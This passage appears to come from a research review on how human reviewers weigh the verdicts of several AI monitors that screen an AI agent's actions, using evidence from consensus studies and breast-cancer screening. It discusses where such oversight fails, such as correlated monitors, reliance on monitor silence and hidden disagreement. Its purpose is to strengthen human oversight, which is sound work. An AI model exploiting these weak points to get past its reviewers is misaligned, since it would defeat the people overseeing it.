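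On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions more than a lone opponent did, by about three quarters of a standard deviation after the last of four rounds. On questions of preference, the difference was not significant. This is better evidence that the pattern of agreement itself affects people, but the measure counted changes in either direction, and net movement towards or away from the agents' view did not differ reliably between the groups. Three opposing agents also gave more opposing arguments than one did.

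### Applying the results to professional reviewers

A professional reviewer might use several monitors' verdicts better than these participants did. The participants' advisers were all equally accurate, and the participants received no feedback, so unlike a security team, they had no reason or opportunity to learn which advisers to trust. Professionals may also be more accurate on their own than the crowd workers were, and would then need a larger margin before giving up their own judgment.

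Other differences make the experiment look too favourable. Participants spent about 50 minutes on the whole study and had to prove that they had read each explanation. A programmer answering permission prompts may glance at three scores and read none of the reasons. Reviewers at work may also face pressure to follow the monitors that crowd workers do not. Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* that people follow algorithms partly because their organisations treat them as legitimate. A reviewer who overrides three monitors and turns out to be wrong might have to explain that decision to a manager.

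Adding monitors also makes disagreement routine, even when the monitors are accurate. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61% of cases. A reviewer who treats every split as a warning would investigate most cases needlessly. Sasahara and colleagues suggest testing a display that shows the vote margin and an estimate of how likely the majority is to be right.

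Because dangerous actions are rare, the estimate for a flagged action should come from records of how often actions with the same pattern of flags proved harmful. Sasahara and colleagues also recommend keeping a minority warning visible if it concerns a potentially serious risk, even when the screen shows a combined answer.

Reviewers also need to know whether the votes are independent. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that participants who found agents repetitive or scripted often inferred that the agents were coordinating, and resisted them. Some dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and considered the lone dissenter more independent. But people cannot reliably judge independence from tone, since two monitors may describe the same mistake in different words. Lee and Lee suggest showing whether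 agents share tools, memory or sources. A review screen could also note beside a 2–1 vote when both majority monitors run on the same model.

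## Showing the parts of one AI verdict: the used-car experiment

Verdicts from a single model can look like separate opinions when a screen lists them one by one. Mishra and colleagues tested how people respond to such a list, using an AI system that judged the prices of used cars from photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

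This comparison resembles the choice between a combined score and a per-monitor display, except that the overall verdict stayed on the screen in both versions. The task also differed from agent review. Half of the prices were too high, whereas dangerous actions are rare, and participants received a fixed payment, so mistakes did not reduce their pay.

### Four displays of the same advice

The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or assessed used cars, but none was a dealer or professional appraiser. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts supplied the right answers. Participants saw the listing and the AI's advice together and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each page.

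GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, produced the advice in three separate calls. The first call received the photographs and the asking price, the second received the specifications and the price, and the third received everything. The third call supplied the overall verdict, which was therefore not a vote between the other two. Four groups of 60 people saw different displays:

- the overall verdict alone;
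- the overall verdict and the two partial verdicts;
- the overall verdict with a short explanation;
- all three verdicts, each with its own explanation.

### Why the AI was right 75% of the time in both kinds of case

Advisers who agree are usually more likely to be right, as they were in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, so people have a good reason to follow unanimous advice. Mishra and colleagues removed that reason by making the AI's overall verdict equally accurate whether or not its photograph and specification verdicts agreed. They chose 32 listings on which the two agreed and 32 on which they disagreed. In each set, the overall verdict was right on 24 listings and wrong on 8. Each participant saw eight listings from each set, six with a correct overall verdict and two with a wrong one. So if seeing agreement made people follow the AI more, they were responding to the agreement itself and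 not to better advice.

Participants did not know this, and they never learned whether their answers were correct. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes that agreement can be a cue to reliability if the judgments are independent. Participants had few other cues, so trusting agreement was a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar system, but it was wrong here.

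The same design also meant that disagreement did not predict errors. The experiment cannot show whether people would heed disagreement if it predicted errors, or would learn to heed it with feedback.

### What changed when participants saw the parts

The table combines the groups with and without explanations.

| | Parts hidden | Parts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agreed: followed a right verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
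| Parts agreed: overrode a wrong verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Parts disagreed: followed a right verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Parts disagreed: overrode a wrong verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the parts agree made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Per 100 listings on which the parts agreed, participants made about seven more correct decisions by following right verdicts and lost about three by following wrong ones. This net gain of nearly four depended on the AI's 75% accuracy. If people always reacted this way, showing agreement would make their decisions less accurate whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Participants gained 2.2 correct decisions for each AI error they no longer caught, which is probably a bad trade if the errors are monitors clearing destructive deletions as safe.

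Visible conflict barely changed behaviour, but the result for wrong verdicts is imprecise. It comes from 240 decisions with the parts hidden and 240 with them shown, all about the same eight listings. Treating those decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in overrides from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 9.

Even with the parts hidden, participants overrode wrong verdicts more often on listings where the parts disagreed (46.2%) than where they agreed (37.5%). People may have noticed something odd about those cars. The difference may also be due to which cars the researchers happened to pick, since there were only eight such listings of each kind. If it is real, conflict between monitors could help in deciding which cases to send to human reviewers, because people would be better at catching errors in those cases whether or not they saw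 the conflict.

### Which hypotheses failed

Mishra and colleagues registered four hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported only one of them.

- They expected the parts to improve accuracy. Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher with the parts, which was not significant (*p* = 0.074).
- They expected the parts to help more when they disagreed. The estimate pointed the other way.
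- They expected explanations to improve accuracy. This was the hypothesis that the results supported, with a gain of 2.9 points (*p* = 0.025).
- They expected the parts to help more when each came with an explanation. The gain from showing the parts was 3.0 points with explanations and 1.4 without, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment was too small to settle most of these questions. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 3.7 points with the groups pooled, or 5.9 points when comparing only two groups. It could easily have missed a real two-point improvement from showing the parts. Even the supported hypothesis only just passed a one-sided test, which looked only for improvements.

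The difference between how people responded to visible agreement and to visible conflict is much less likely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). That comparison was of how often people followed the AI. The researchers had planned the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts as an exploratory analysis.

Explanations did not clearly help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones either. Participants who saw explanations followed right verdicts more often than those who did not (74.6% against 69.9%) and overrode wrong ones about as often (37.7% against 40.0%). But the data were also consistent with explanations making people follow both kinds of verdict more. Between the plainest display and the fullest, the share of right verdicts that people followed rose by about ten points, and the share of wrong verdicts they followed rose by about eight. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants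 would have scored 75% by always following the AI.

### Agreement as independent confirmation

Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants took the two partial verdicts as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model. Reid and colleagues describe two ways AI agents can reach a false consensus. The agents may share a model and so make the same mistakes, or they may see one another's answers and change their own to match. The three calls in the car experiment were separate, so only the first was possible.

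However, the choice of listings made agreement uninformative here, not the shared model. The two partial verdicts used different evidence apart from the price, so their agreement might well have been informative on an ordinary sample of cars. The experiment also did not vary whether the verdicts came from one model or two. People may simply have found three matching labels more persuasive than one.

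*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) presents evidence that people overlook shared sources. In the first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

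Ratings were 15 points higher with four experts than in the third group, and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The 2-point difference was not significant. The result was the same among people who correctly identified every source, so inattention does not explain the lack of a significant difference.

In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources. Among those people, four sources raised ratings by 20 points, and a single repeated source still raised them by 14. The difference was not significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

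People did discount repetition when the claim was that a bear had been seen at a school. Ratings rose by 23 points when several students each said they had seen it, but by only 4 when articles all quoted the same student. It is easy to see that several articles quoting one student amount to one witness, but harder to see that two assessments of a car, or of an agent's command, may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

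Later research suggests that the illusion has limits. In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Perfors and Ransom argue that people do take independence into account if they can see why it matters. The University of New South Wales's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments by the university's psychologists. When participants learned that the sources had used different data and methods, they found a true consensus more convincing than a false one, though they still gave the false one some weight.

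In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts that supported a claim about genetically modified crops. After the first few posts, people were about equally confident in the claim whether the posts cited one expert or several. As they saw more posts, their confidence kept rising if the posts cited several experts but levelled off if they cited only one. A review screen with three monitors falls in the early range, where people made little distinction between one source and several.

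People also differ considerably in how much weight they give to independent agreement. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 claims, and most were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% of the participants consistently preferred independent agreement.

A simpler display may help. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count overlapping information twice. They scored this error from 0, for someone who allows fully for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The median was 0.68 in the main version of the task but 0.00 in a less complex version, reported in the appendix. Higher stakes hardly changed the error. For a review screen, these results favour grouping verdicts that share a model under one heading over listing them separately with a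 warning.

### Why visible conflict had no effect

People followed the AI less when a second opinion dissented in the film-review experiment and when an adviser dissented in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. In the used-car experiment, disagreement between the parts of one verdict had no such effect. One plausible reason is that participants assumed the conflict had already been resolved, because the overall verdict came from a system that had seen both the photographs and the specifications. Reviewers would not have that assurance if their screen showed three monitors and no overall verdict.

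Mishra and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. The screen showed that the parts disagreed but did not indicate whether this made the overall verdict less reliable. The photograph verdicts tended to favour "reasonable", so participants may have learned to take little notice when they conflicted with the specifications. The explanations did not help participants resolve the conflict, because one described only the car's visible condition and the other only its specifications. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked at the partial verdicts, so some may never have noticed the conflict.

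They suggest that designers tell people how disagreement relates to errors, if it does, and explain the conflict itself. For the directory deletion, the explanation might read: "The second monitor found a link to files outside the project. The third monitor did not look inside the directory." The reviewer would then know why the scores differ and what to check.

### More detail can replace checking

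Screens can also break a verdict down by showing where the AI is uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. They could check its answers by opening links or searching the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of three displays:

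- a single percentage for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for each step;
- the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they behaved differently. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but participants who saw it checked less. They clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Both the diagram and the single percentage made people less confident in their own answers.

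Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated reading the diagram as a way of checking. A reviewer might similarly study a neat breakdown of three monitors' findings and never open the directory. But the displays also differed in layout and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of detail. The researchers deliberately left the estimates uncalibrated, as they often are in real products. Calibrated estimates might have had different effects.

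### Showing the parts only when they conflict

Mishra and colleagues propose, as one option, that a system show its partial verdicts only when they disagree. This would remove the visible agreement that made people overlook errors, but also the accuracy gain that came with it, and their results give no sign that showing disagreement would make up for the loss. In the car experiment, this display would probably have left participants about as accurate as those who saw only the overall verdict. The proposal makes more sense where missed errors cause serious harm and disagreement predicts them.

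Nobody in the experiment used such a display, but reviewers who did would soon learn that a missing breakdown means there is no conflict, and could then infer the agreement the designer had tried to hide. Research on misinformation gives a reason to expect this. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

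Some of this reassurance would be justified. Suppose the combined verdict is wrong on 10% of actions, and the monitors conflict on 20% of actions, where the verdict is wrong 30% of the time. Actions with conflict then account for 6 of every 10 errors, and the verdict is wrong on only 5% of the remaining actions. The more strongly conflict predicts errors, the more its absence should reassure reviewers. But reviewers might treat that 5% as zero. In the car experiment, the error rate was 25% with or without conflict, so the absence of conflict would not have made an error any less likely.

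A blank space is also ambiguous. It could mean that three monitors agreed, that only one of them ran, or that two runs of the same model repeated one mistake. A screen can make clear whether all three ran by always listing the monitors that completed their checks, even when it hides their scores. To measure the remaining confusion, a company could give reviewers the same planted cases with the parts always hidden, always shown, or shown only when they conflict, and compare how many errors reviewers catch when the monitors agree. It should repeat the test after reviewers have used the display for some weeks, because they need time to learn what a blank space means.

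## Breast screening: when radiologists and AI disagree

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer judge thousands of scans a year, whereas participants in the used-car experiment judged unfamiliar cases for a fixed fee. Many screening programmes have long had a procedure for settling disagreements between two people who examine the same scan. Several programmes have now tried replacing one of those people with an AI system, which scores and flags scans much as a monitor does.

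### Double reading, recall and arbitration

In double reading, two specialist readers examine every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Each decides whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for more images and sometimes a biopsy. If neither reader is suspicious, she gets a normal result. If only one is, the case goes to arbitration, often by a pair or panel of readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* that some British services arbitrate only these disagreements, while others also arbitrate scans that both readers flagged.

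Services also differ in what the second reader sees. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five British services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, and in the fifth, the second reader worked blind, without seeing it. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes British and Hungarian sites where the second reader could choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, both readers work blind, and only the panel sees both opinions.

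### Recalls by source of the flag in Stockholm

The Stockholm hospital ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial in 2021 and 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read every scan without access to the others' results. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They had what amounts to a full per-monitor display, including the AI's score for the whole scan, an outline of each area it marked as suspicious, and a score for each area.

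One radiologist and the AI together led to 261 detected cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The radiologist and AI flagged 21% more scans, but the panel dismissed so many of them that recalls fell by 4%. The hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI in mid-2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later analysed data from 54,991 women and sorted the 5,489 flagged scans by who or what had flagged them (*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, 2025).

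| Flagged by | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
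| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

The panel recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the scan as when only the AI had. But it took 29 recalls to find each cancer when the radiologist had flagged the scan, compared with between four and five when the AI had. The gap is smaller if only invasive cancers count. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of recalls from the AI's flags found invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of recalls from one radiologist's.

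When one radiologist had flagged a scan, an AI flag raised the panel's recall rate from 14% to 39%, and when both radiologists had, it raised the rate from 57% to 83%. A second radiologist's flag had a larger effect, adding about 43 percentage points whether or not the AI had flagged the scan. But the number of cancers found per flagged scan was roughly twenty times as high when the AI had flagged the scan, and only three times as high when a second radiologist had. Part of the twentyfold difference arises because the panel found more cancers wherever it recalled more women. Even among recalled women, though, the AI's flag distinguished cancers from false alarms much better than a second radiologist's did.

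These figures suggest that the panel required stronger evidence to act on an AI flag than on a radiologist's. If it had applied the same standard to both, we might expect recalls from each source to turn out to be cancer about equally often. The figures don't prove that the standards differed, because they are averages, and a difference in standards affects borderline cases. For example, if the AI flagged a few clearly suspicious scans and many clearly harmless ones, a panel that trusted the AI and radiologists equally would recall only the suspicious ones and find cancer in many of them.

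Dembrower and colleagues offer two explanations. In their 2023 paper, they suggest that when only the AI had flagged a scan, the panel knew that two radiologists had already found nothing, which nudged it towards dismissal. In their 2025 analysis, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they add that the AI may flag scans whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist.

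The trial could not show whether the panel's caution led to deaths or only spared women needless tests. The panel dismissed 1,800 scans that only the AI had flagged, and those women had no further tests. Some of them may have had cancer, which would be found only later, if it caused symptoms or showed up at the next screening. Dembrower and colleagues planned a follow-up after 23 months. AuntMinnie reported in March 2025 that the analysis was still to come, and no results appear to have been published since.

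An older Norwegian study, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, gives some reason for concern about dismissed scans in general. Two human readers scored each scan. Women whose scans a panel had discussed and dismissed had higher odds of a later cancer diagnosis than women whose scans neither reader had flagged. In 23% of the cancers that screening did detect, only one of the two readers had flagged the scan.

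### Following up the flags that panels dismissed in London

Warren and colleagues could count the missed cancers because they used old scans. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening services, mostly from 2016, and followed each woman's outcome for 39 months. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. The researchers compared the original two human readers with a pairing in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Several of the researchers work at Google.

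The two arrangements together produced 8,732 cases for arbitration. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, decided these cases afresh. Each pair first looked at the current images and any from the previous screening. In the arrangement with AI, the pair then saw the first reader's notes and sketches and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas, but not the AI's scores. In the all-human arrangement, the pair saw notes from both readers instead.

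The table shows the share of women flagged before arbitration and the share recalled after it. An interval cancer is one found between screenings, after a normal result. A next-round cancer is one found at the next screening, about three years later.

| | First reader and AI: before | After | Two human readers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the original screening found (352) | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
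| Interval cancers (136) | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 11.8% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 3.5% |

When the AI was the second reader, at least one of the two readers flagged more than twice as many of the interval and next-round cancers as when both readers were human. Arbitration then removed nearly all of that advantage. But the arbitrating pairs also correctly overruled 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 AI recalls of women without cancer that reached arbitration. After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well.

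The pairs also overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were ones that the original screening had caught, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues checked where the AI had placed its boxes in the 84 cases with a recorded tumour location:

- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas.
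- In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked the wrong place.

In those last 36 cases, the woman had cancer, but the pair was right to reject what the AI had marked. The AI had marked a real tumour in 48 cases.

Altogether, the pairs overruled 2,400 AI recalls, and 93 of the women involved (3.9%) had cancer within 39 months. This was more than twice the rate among all the women in the study (1.6%), so an AI recall still indicated a higher risk of cancer even when the pair overruled it. But if the pairs had upheld all 2,400, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each woman with it. Not all of the 93 recalls would have led to an earlier diagnosis, because a tumour that becomes visible three years later may not show up in further tests at the time of screening.

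Distrust of the AI can explain only part of the loss. In the all-human arrangement, arbitration panels also dismissed about 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that a reader had flagged, compared with 75% in the arrangement with AI. Early signs of cancer are faint, and panels reject many of them whether a human or the AI flags them.

Several things may explain the rest. The AI does not compare a scan with earlier ones, and the readers knew this. Previous images were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers but only about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. A pair of readers who saw no change since the last screening could reasonably dismiss the flag, even if doing so turned out to be wrong. False boxes may also have distracted the readers. The overruled cases had 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. In a survey afterwards,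 15 of the 21 readers who replied "somewhat trusted" the AI. Twelve said it too readily flagged calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

Warren and colleagues suggest that showing a confidence value for each box might help readers recognise the correct ones. The Stockholm panel had these values but still recalled few women whom only the AI had flagged. However, the two studies used different AI systems and different kinds of arbitration, and neither compared displays with and without confidence values.

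Using AI as the second reader also raised the share of cases sent to arbitration, from 3.9% to 9.4% at the service that arbitrates only disagreements and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, respectively, if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Of all the arbitrated cases in the study, 93% involved women without cancer, and so many false alarms risk causing alert fatigue.

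### Reading with the AI's marks on the screen

In both Stockholm and London, radiologists saw the AI's output only after someone had read the scan without it. Many hospitals instead use AI to mark suspicious areas while the reader works, where the usual worry is that readers will follow it too much. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ratings from a supposed AI system, some deliberately wrong. Radiologists, even very experienced ones, rated scans much less accurately when the suggested rating was wrong.

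Either automation bias or anchoring could have this effect, and eye-tracking can help separate them by showing whether readers search the image less. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, judged them again with Lunit's AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and falsely marked something in another 14.

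On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 with AI compared with 0.47 without. That drop of about 6% looks too small to explain the loss of almost half the detected cancers, so anchoring may also have played a part. But the 6% is an average over the whole image, and the drop may have been much larger where the cancers were.

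On the 14 scans where the AI marked something harmless, readers unexpectedly did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% without it. The reason may be that low scores reassured readers more than the marks alarmed them. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI had marked three areas on a normal scan, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the scan unaided, but only two did after seeing those marks. If low scores do reassure people, a per-monitor display that shows a score of 0.35 could lead a reviewer to approve an action that looked suspicious without it.

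A simpler explanation for both changes is that readers may have become less willing to recall anyone the second time. The study cannot rule this out, because every reader worked without AI first and no group read the scans twice without it. The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with AI, and that with more experience they could either learn its weaknesses or become complacent.

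An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found a more favourable result. With AI, radiologists detected cancer more accurately, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The two findings are compatible because concentrating on what the AI marks helps when the marks are right and hurts when a cancer lies elsewhere. The overall effect depends on how often each happens.

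Reviewers of agents could likewise come to rely on a monitor's silence and approve the rare dangerous action that it missed.

### Second readers who know the first opinion

Colleagues' opinions influence readers too. In Scotland, the second reader starts blind but can choose to view the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 83,265 screenings there and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. This could be sensible deference or undue influence. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration but did not find significantly more or fewer cancers.

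The same trade-off applies when a person reviews the verdicts of several monitors. A reviewer who has seen the verdicts will probably disagree with them less often, which saves time but makes the reviewer's agreement less useful as a check.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a French experiment, tested whether it matters if second readers know that the first opinion came from an AI. Four radiologists each reviewed scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. On every scan, they saw boxes drawn by either a colleague or an AI, and the two kinds of boxes looked the same. For a random half of the cases, the radiologists were also told which had drawn them.

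Second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. They had figures on the AI's accuracy, which may have helped them know what to look out for. This modestly supports naming the monitor behind each verdict on a review screen and stating how often it errs.

Their odds of correcting an error were also about twice as high when the AI had made it as when a colleague had. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to well-founded scepticism. The AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise, since many were marks on harmless features. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

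Second readers dismissed thirteen cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in every case the first reader was the AI. They knew this in seven cases but not in the other six. With so few cases the comparison is rough, but prejudice against AI cannot explain the six dismissals by readers who didn't know they were overruling an AI. Most of the tumours were small or subtle, which supports the suggestion that the Stockholm panel dismissed AI flags partly because the signs were hard to see.

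Across all 1,760 double readings, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Missed cancers may be harder to find. A box also shows the second reader where to check for a false alarm, but a missed cancer has no box. The experiment cannot show how much seeing the first opinion affected these results, because every second reader saw it.

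In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, as the lowest-effort protection against anchoring. The software in a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, included a version of this. Its "safety net" appears only if the radiologist has judged a scan unsuspicious and the AI's score is above a set threshold. It shows a warning and the location, and the radiologist can then change the assessment.

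This resembles Mishra and colleagues' proposal to show separate verdicts only when they conflict, except that here the reviewer has already committed to an answer. It also targets the more serious error, since the warning can prompt readers to recall a woman they would have cleared. It cannot help when the AI also misses the cancer.

### Calling a second reader only when the AI disagrees

A screening service can also use disagreement to decide which scans need a second person. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) simulated such a workflow on 280,594 past screenings:

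1. A human reader judges the scan.
2. If the AI reaches the same verdict, it counts as the second reader, and the case proceeds as if two readers had agreed.
3. If the AI disagrees, a second human reads the scan, and the service follows its usual procedure from there.

The AI agreed with the first reader in 87% of cases, which left 35,199 for a second human to read. If those disagreements had all gone straight to arbitration, as they would with the AI as an ordinary second reader, panels would have had to settle 13% of all cases. Because a second human read them before arbitration, panels had to settle only 2%, or 5,056 cases. Cancer detection and the other screening measures were at least as good as with two human readers, within the margins the researchers had set.

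The saving comes from limiting the AI's role. When the AI disagrees with the first reader, a second person reads the scan, and the AI's result no longer counts. If both humans clear a scan that the AI flagged, the woman is not recalled and no panel discusses her case. In Stockholm, only the AI flagged the scans of 19 women with cancer. This workflow would have missed all 19, as would ordinary double reading.

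The simulation relied on decisions that second readers had made in normal work, when most scans were unremarkable. In the new workflow, they would see only disputed scans, and the researchers say that how this would affect them still needs study. Even if the AI's verdict is hidden, a second reader who knows the rule and can see that the first reader cleared the scan can infer that the AI flagged it. Similarly, a company that sends reviewers only the actions on which its monitors disagree reveals something about the scores, even if it doesn't display them.

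Simulations of this kind also cannot show any gain from cancers that only the AI flagged. When Sharma and colleagues simulated the AI as an ordinary second reader, arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. They had no new panel to settle the extra disagreements, so they used the historical arbitration decision or, if there was none, the historical second reader's opinion. A woman whom both original readers had cleared therefore stayed cleared even if the AI flagged her. This is why the London study needed people to make the decisions again.

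A Swedish randomised trial, MASAI, provides the best evidence that AI can improve screening in live use. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them. HealthDay reports that, among nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading detected 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the trial changed both how many radiologists read each scan and what they saw, it does not show how much each change contributed.

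How often radiologists and AI disagree depends partly on the AI's threshold for flagging a scan. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI in the background at two London services in 2023, with thresholds based on scans from 2016, it flagged 11–12% of scans, while first readers flagged 4–5%. After about two weeks, a new threshold lowered the AI's rate to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from 2026, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how services settle disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. Similarly, a company that sets its monitors' thresholds using last year's agents could overload its reviewers when it installs a new model.

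### Radiologists and reviewers of agents

Breast screening is a closer match for agent review than most experiments with AI advice are, because its base rates are low. In the Stockholm trial, screening found cancer in about 0.5% of the women, and only about 4% of the flagged scans led to a diagnosis. Most flagged actions in agent review are likely to be false alarms too.

The working conditions are less alike. The London readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience, decided in pairs, and had to go through all the images first. A programmer who answers an approval prompt usually decides alone and within seconds. A company's security team is more like an arbitration panel, especially if it opens the case after the agent has stopped. Screening also involves one AI and at least one earlier human opinion, whereas a person reviewing an agent's actions may have results from three monitors and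 no colleague's opinion. The Stockholm panel may have been influenced by two colleagues who saw nothing, but two monitors that flagged nothing might influence a reviewer less.

The stakes in breast screening differ in size and kind from those in reviewing an AI agent's actions. A missed cancer can be fatal, and a false recall causes anxiety and further tests, but the panel mainly decides whether to investigate and does not have to decide on treatment. A reviewer who must approve or block an action can't choose to investigate first unless the interface offers that option. In London, the first human reading took place about two days after the scan, which would be far too slow for an agent in the middle of a task.

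Feedback may be the most important difference. A panel that recalls a woman can learn within weeks whether she has cancer, but if it dismisses a flag, it may learn nothing for years and may never connect a later cancer with that decision. Radiologists therefore soon see the AI's false alarms but rarely see the cancers they dismissed, which could make them trust it less than it deserves. With agents, the feedback is often the opposite. If a reviewer approves a deletion that destroys someone's files, there will soon be a complaint, but nobody finds out whether a blocked deletion would have done any harm.

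Reviewers of agents have one advantage over radiologists, because a company can often run a disputed command in a copy of the system and see what it does. If it did this for a random sample of the flags reviewers dismissed and the actions they blocked, it could learn within days how often they wrongly overrule each monitor.

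## Drug alerts and hospital alarms

Radiologists who arbitrate scans have set aside time to judge them, but a doctor who gets a drug alert is in the middle of another task, like a programmer who gets an approval prompt. Most drug alerts require no action. Hospital software records each response, so researchers can count how often clinicians heed the alerts across hundreds of thousands of cases.

### How an interaction alert works

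Some medicines are harmful when taken together. When a doctor orders a medicine, the prescribing software checks whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines, using a database that rates the severity of each known interaction. If the severity reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert usually gives the nature of the interaction and the possible harm, and often includes advice to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop a medicine.

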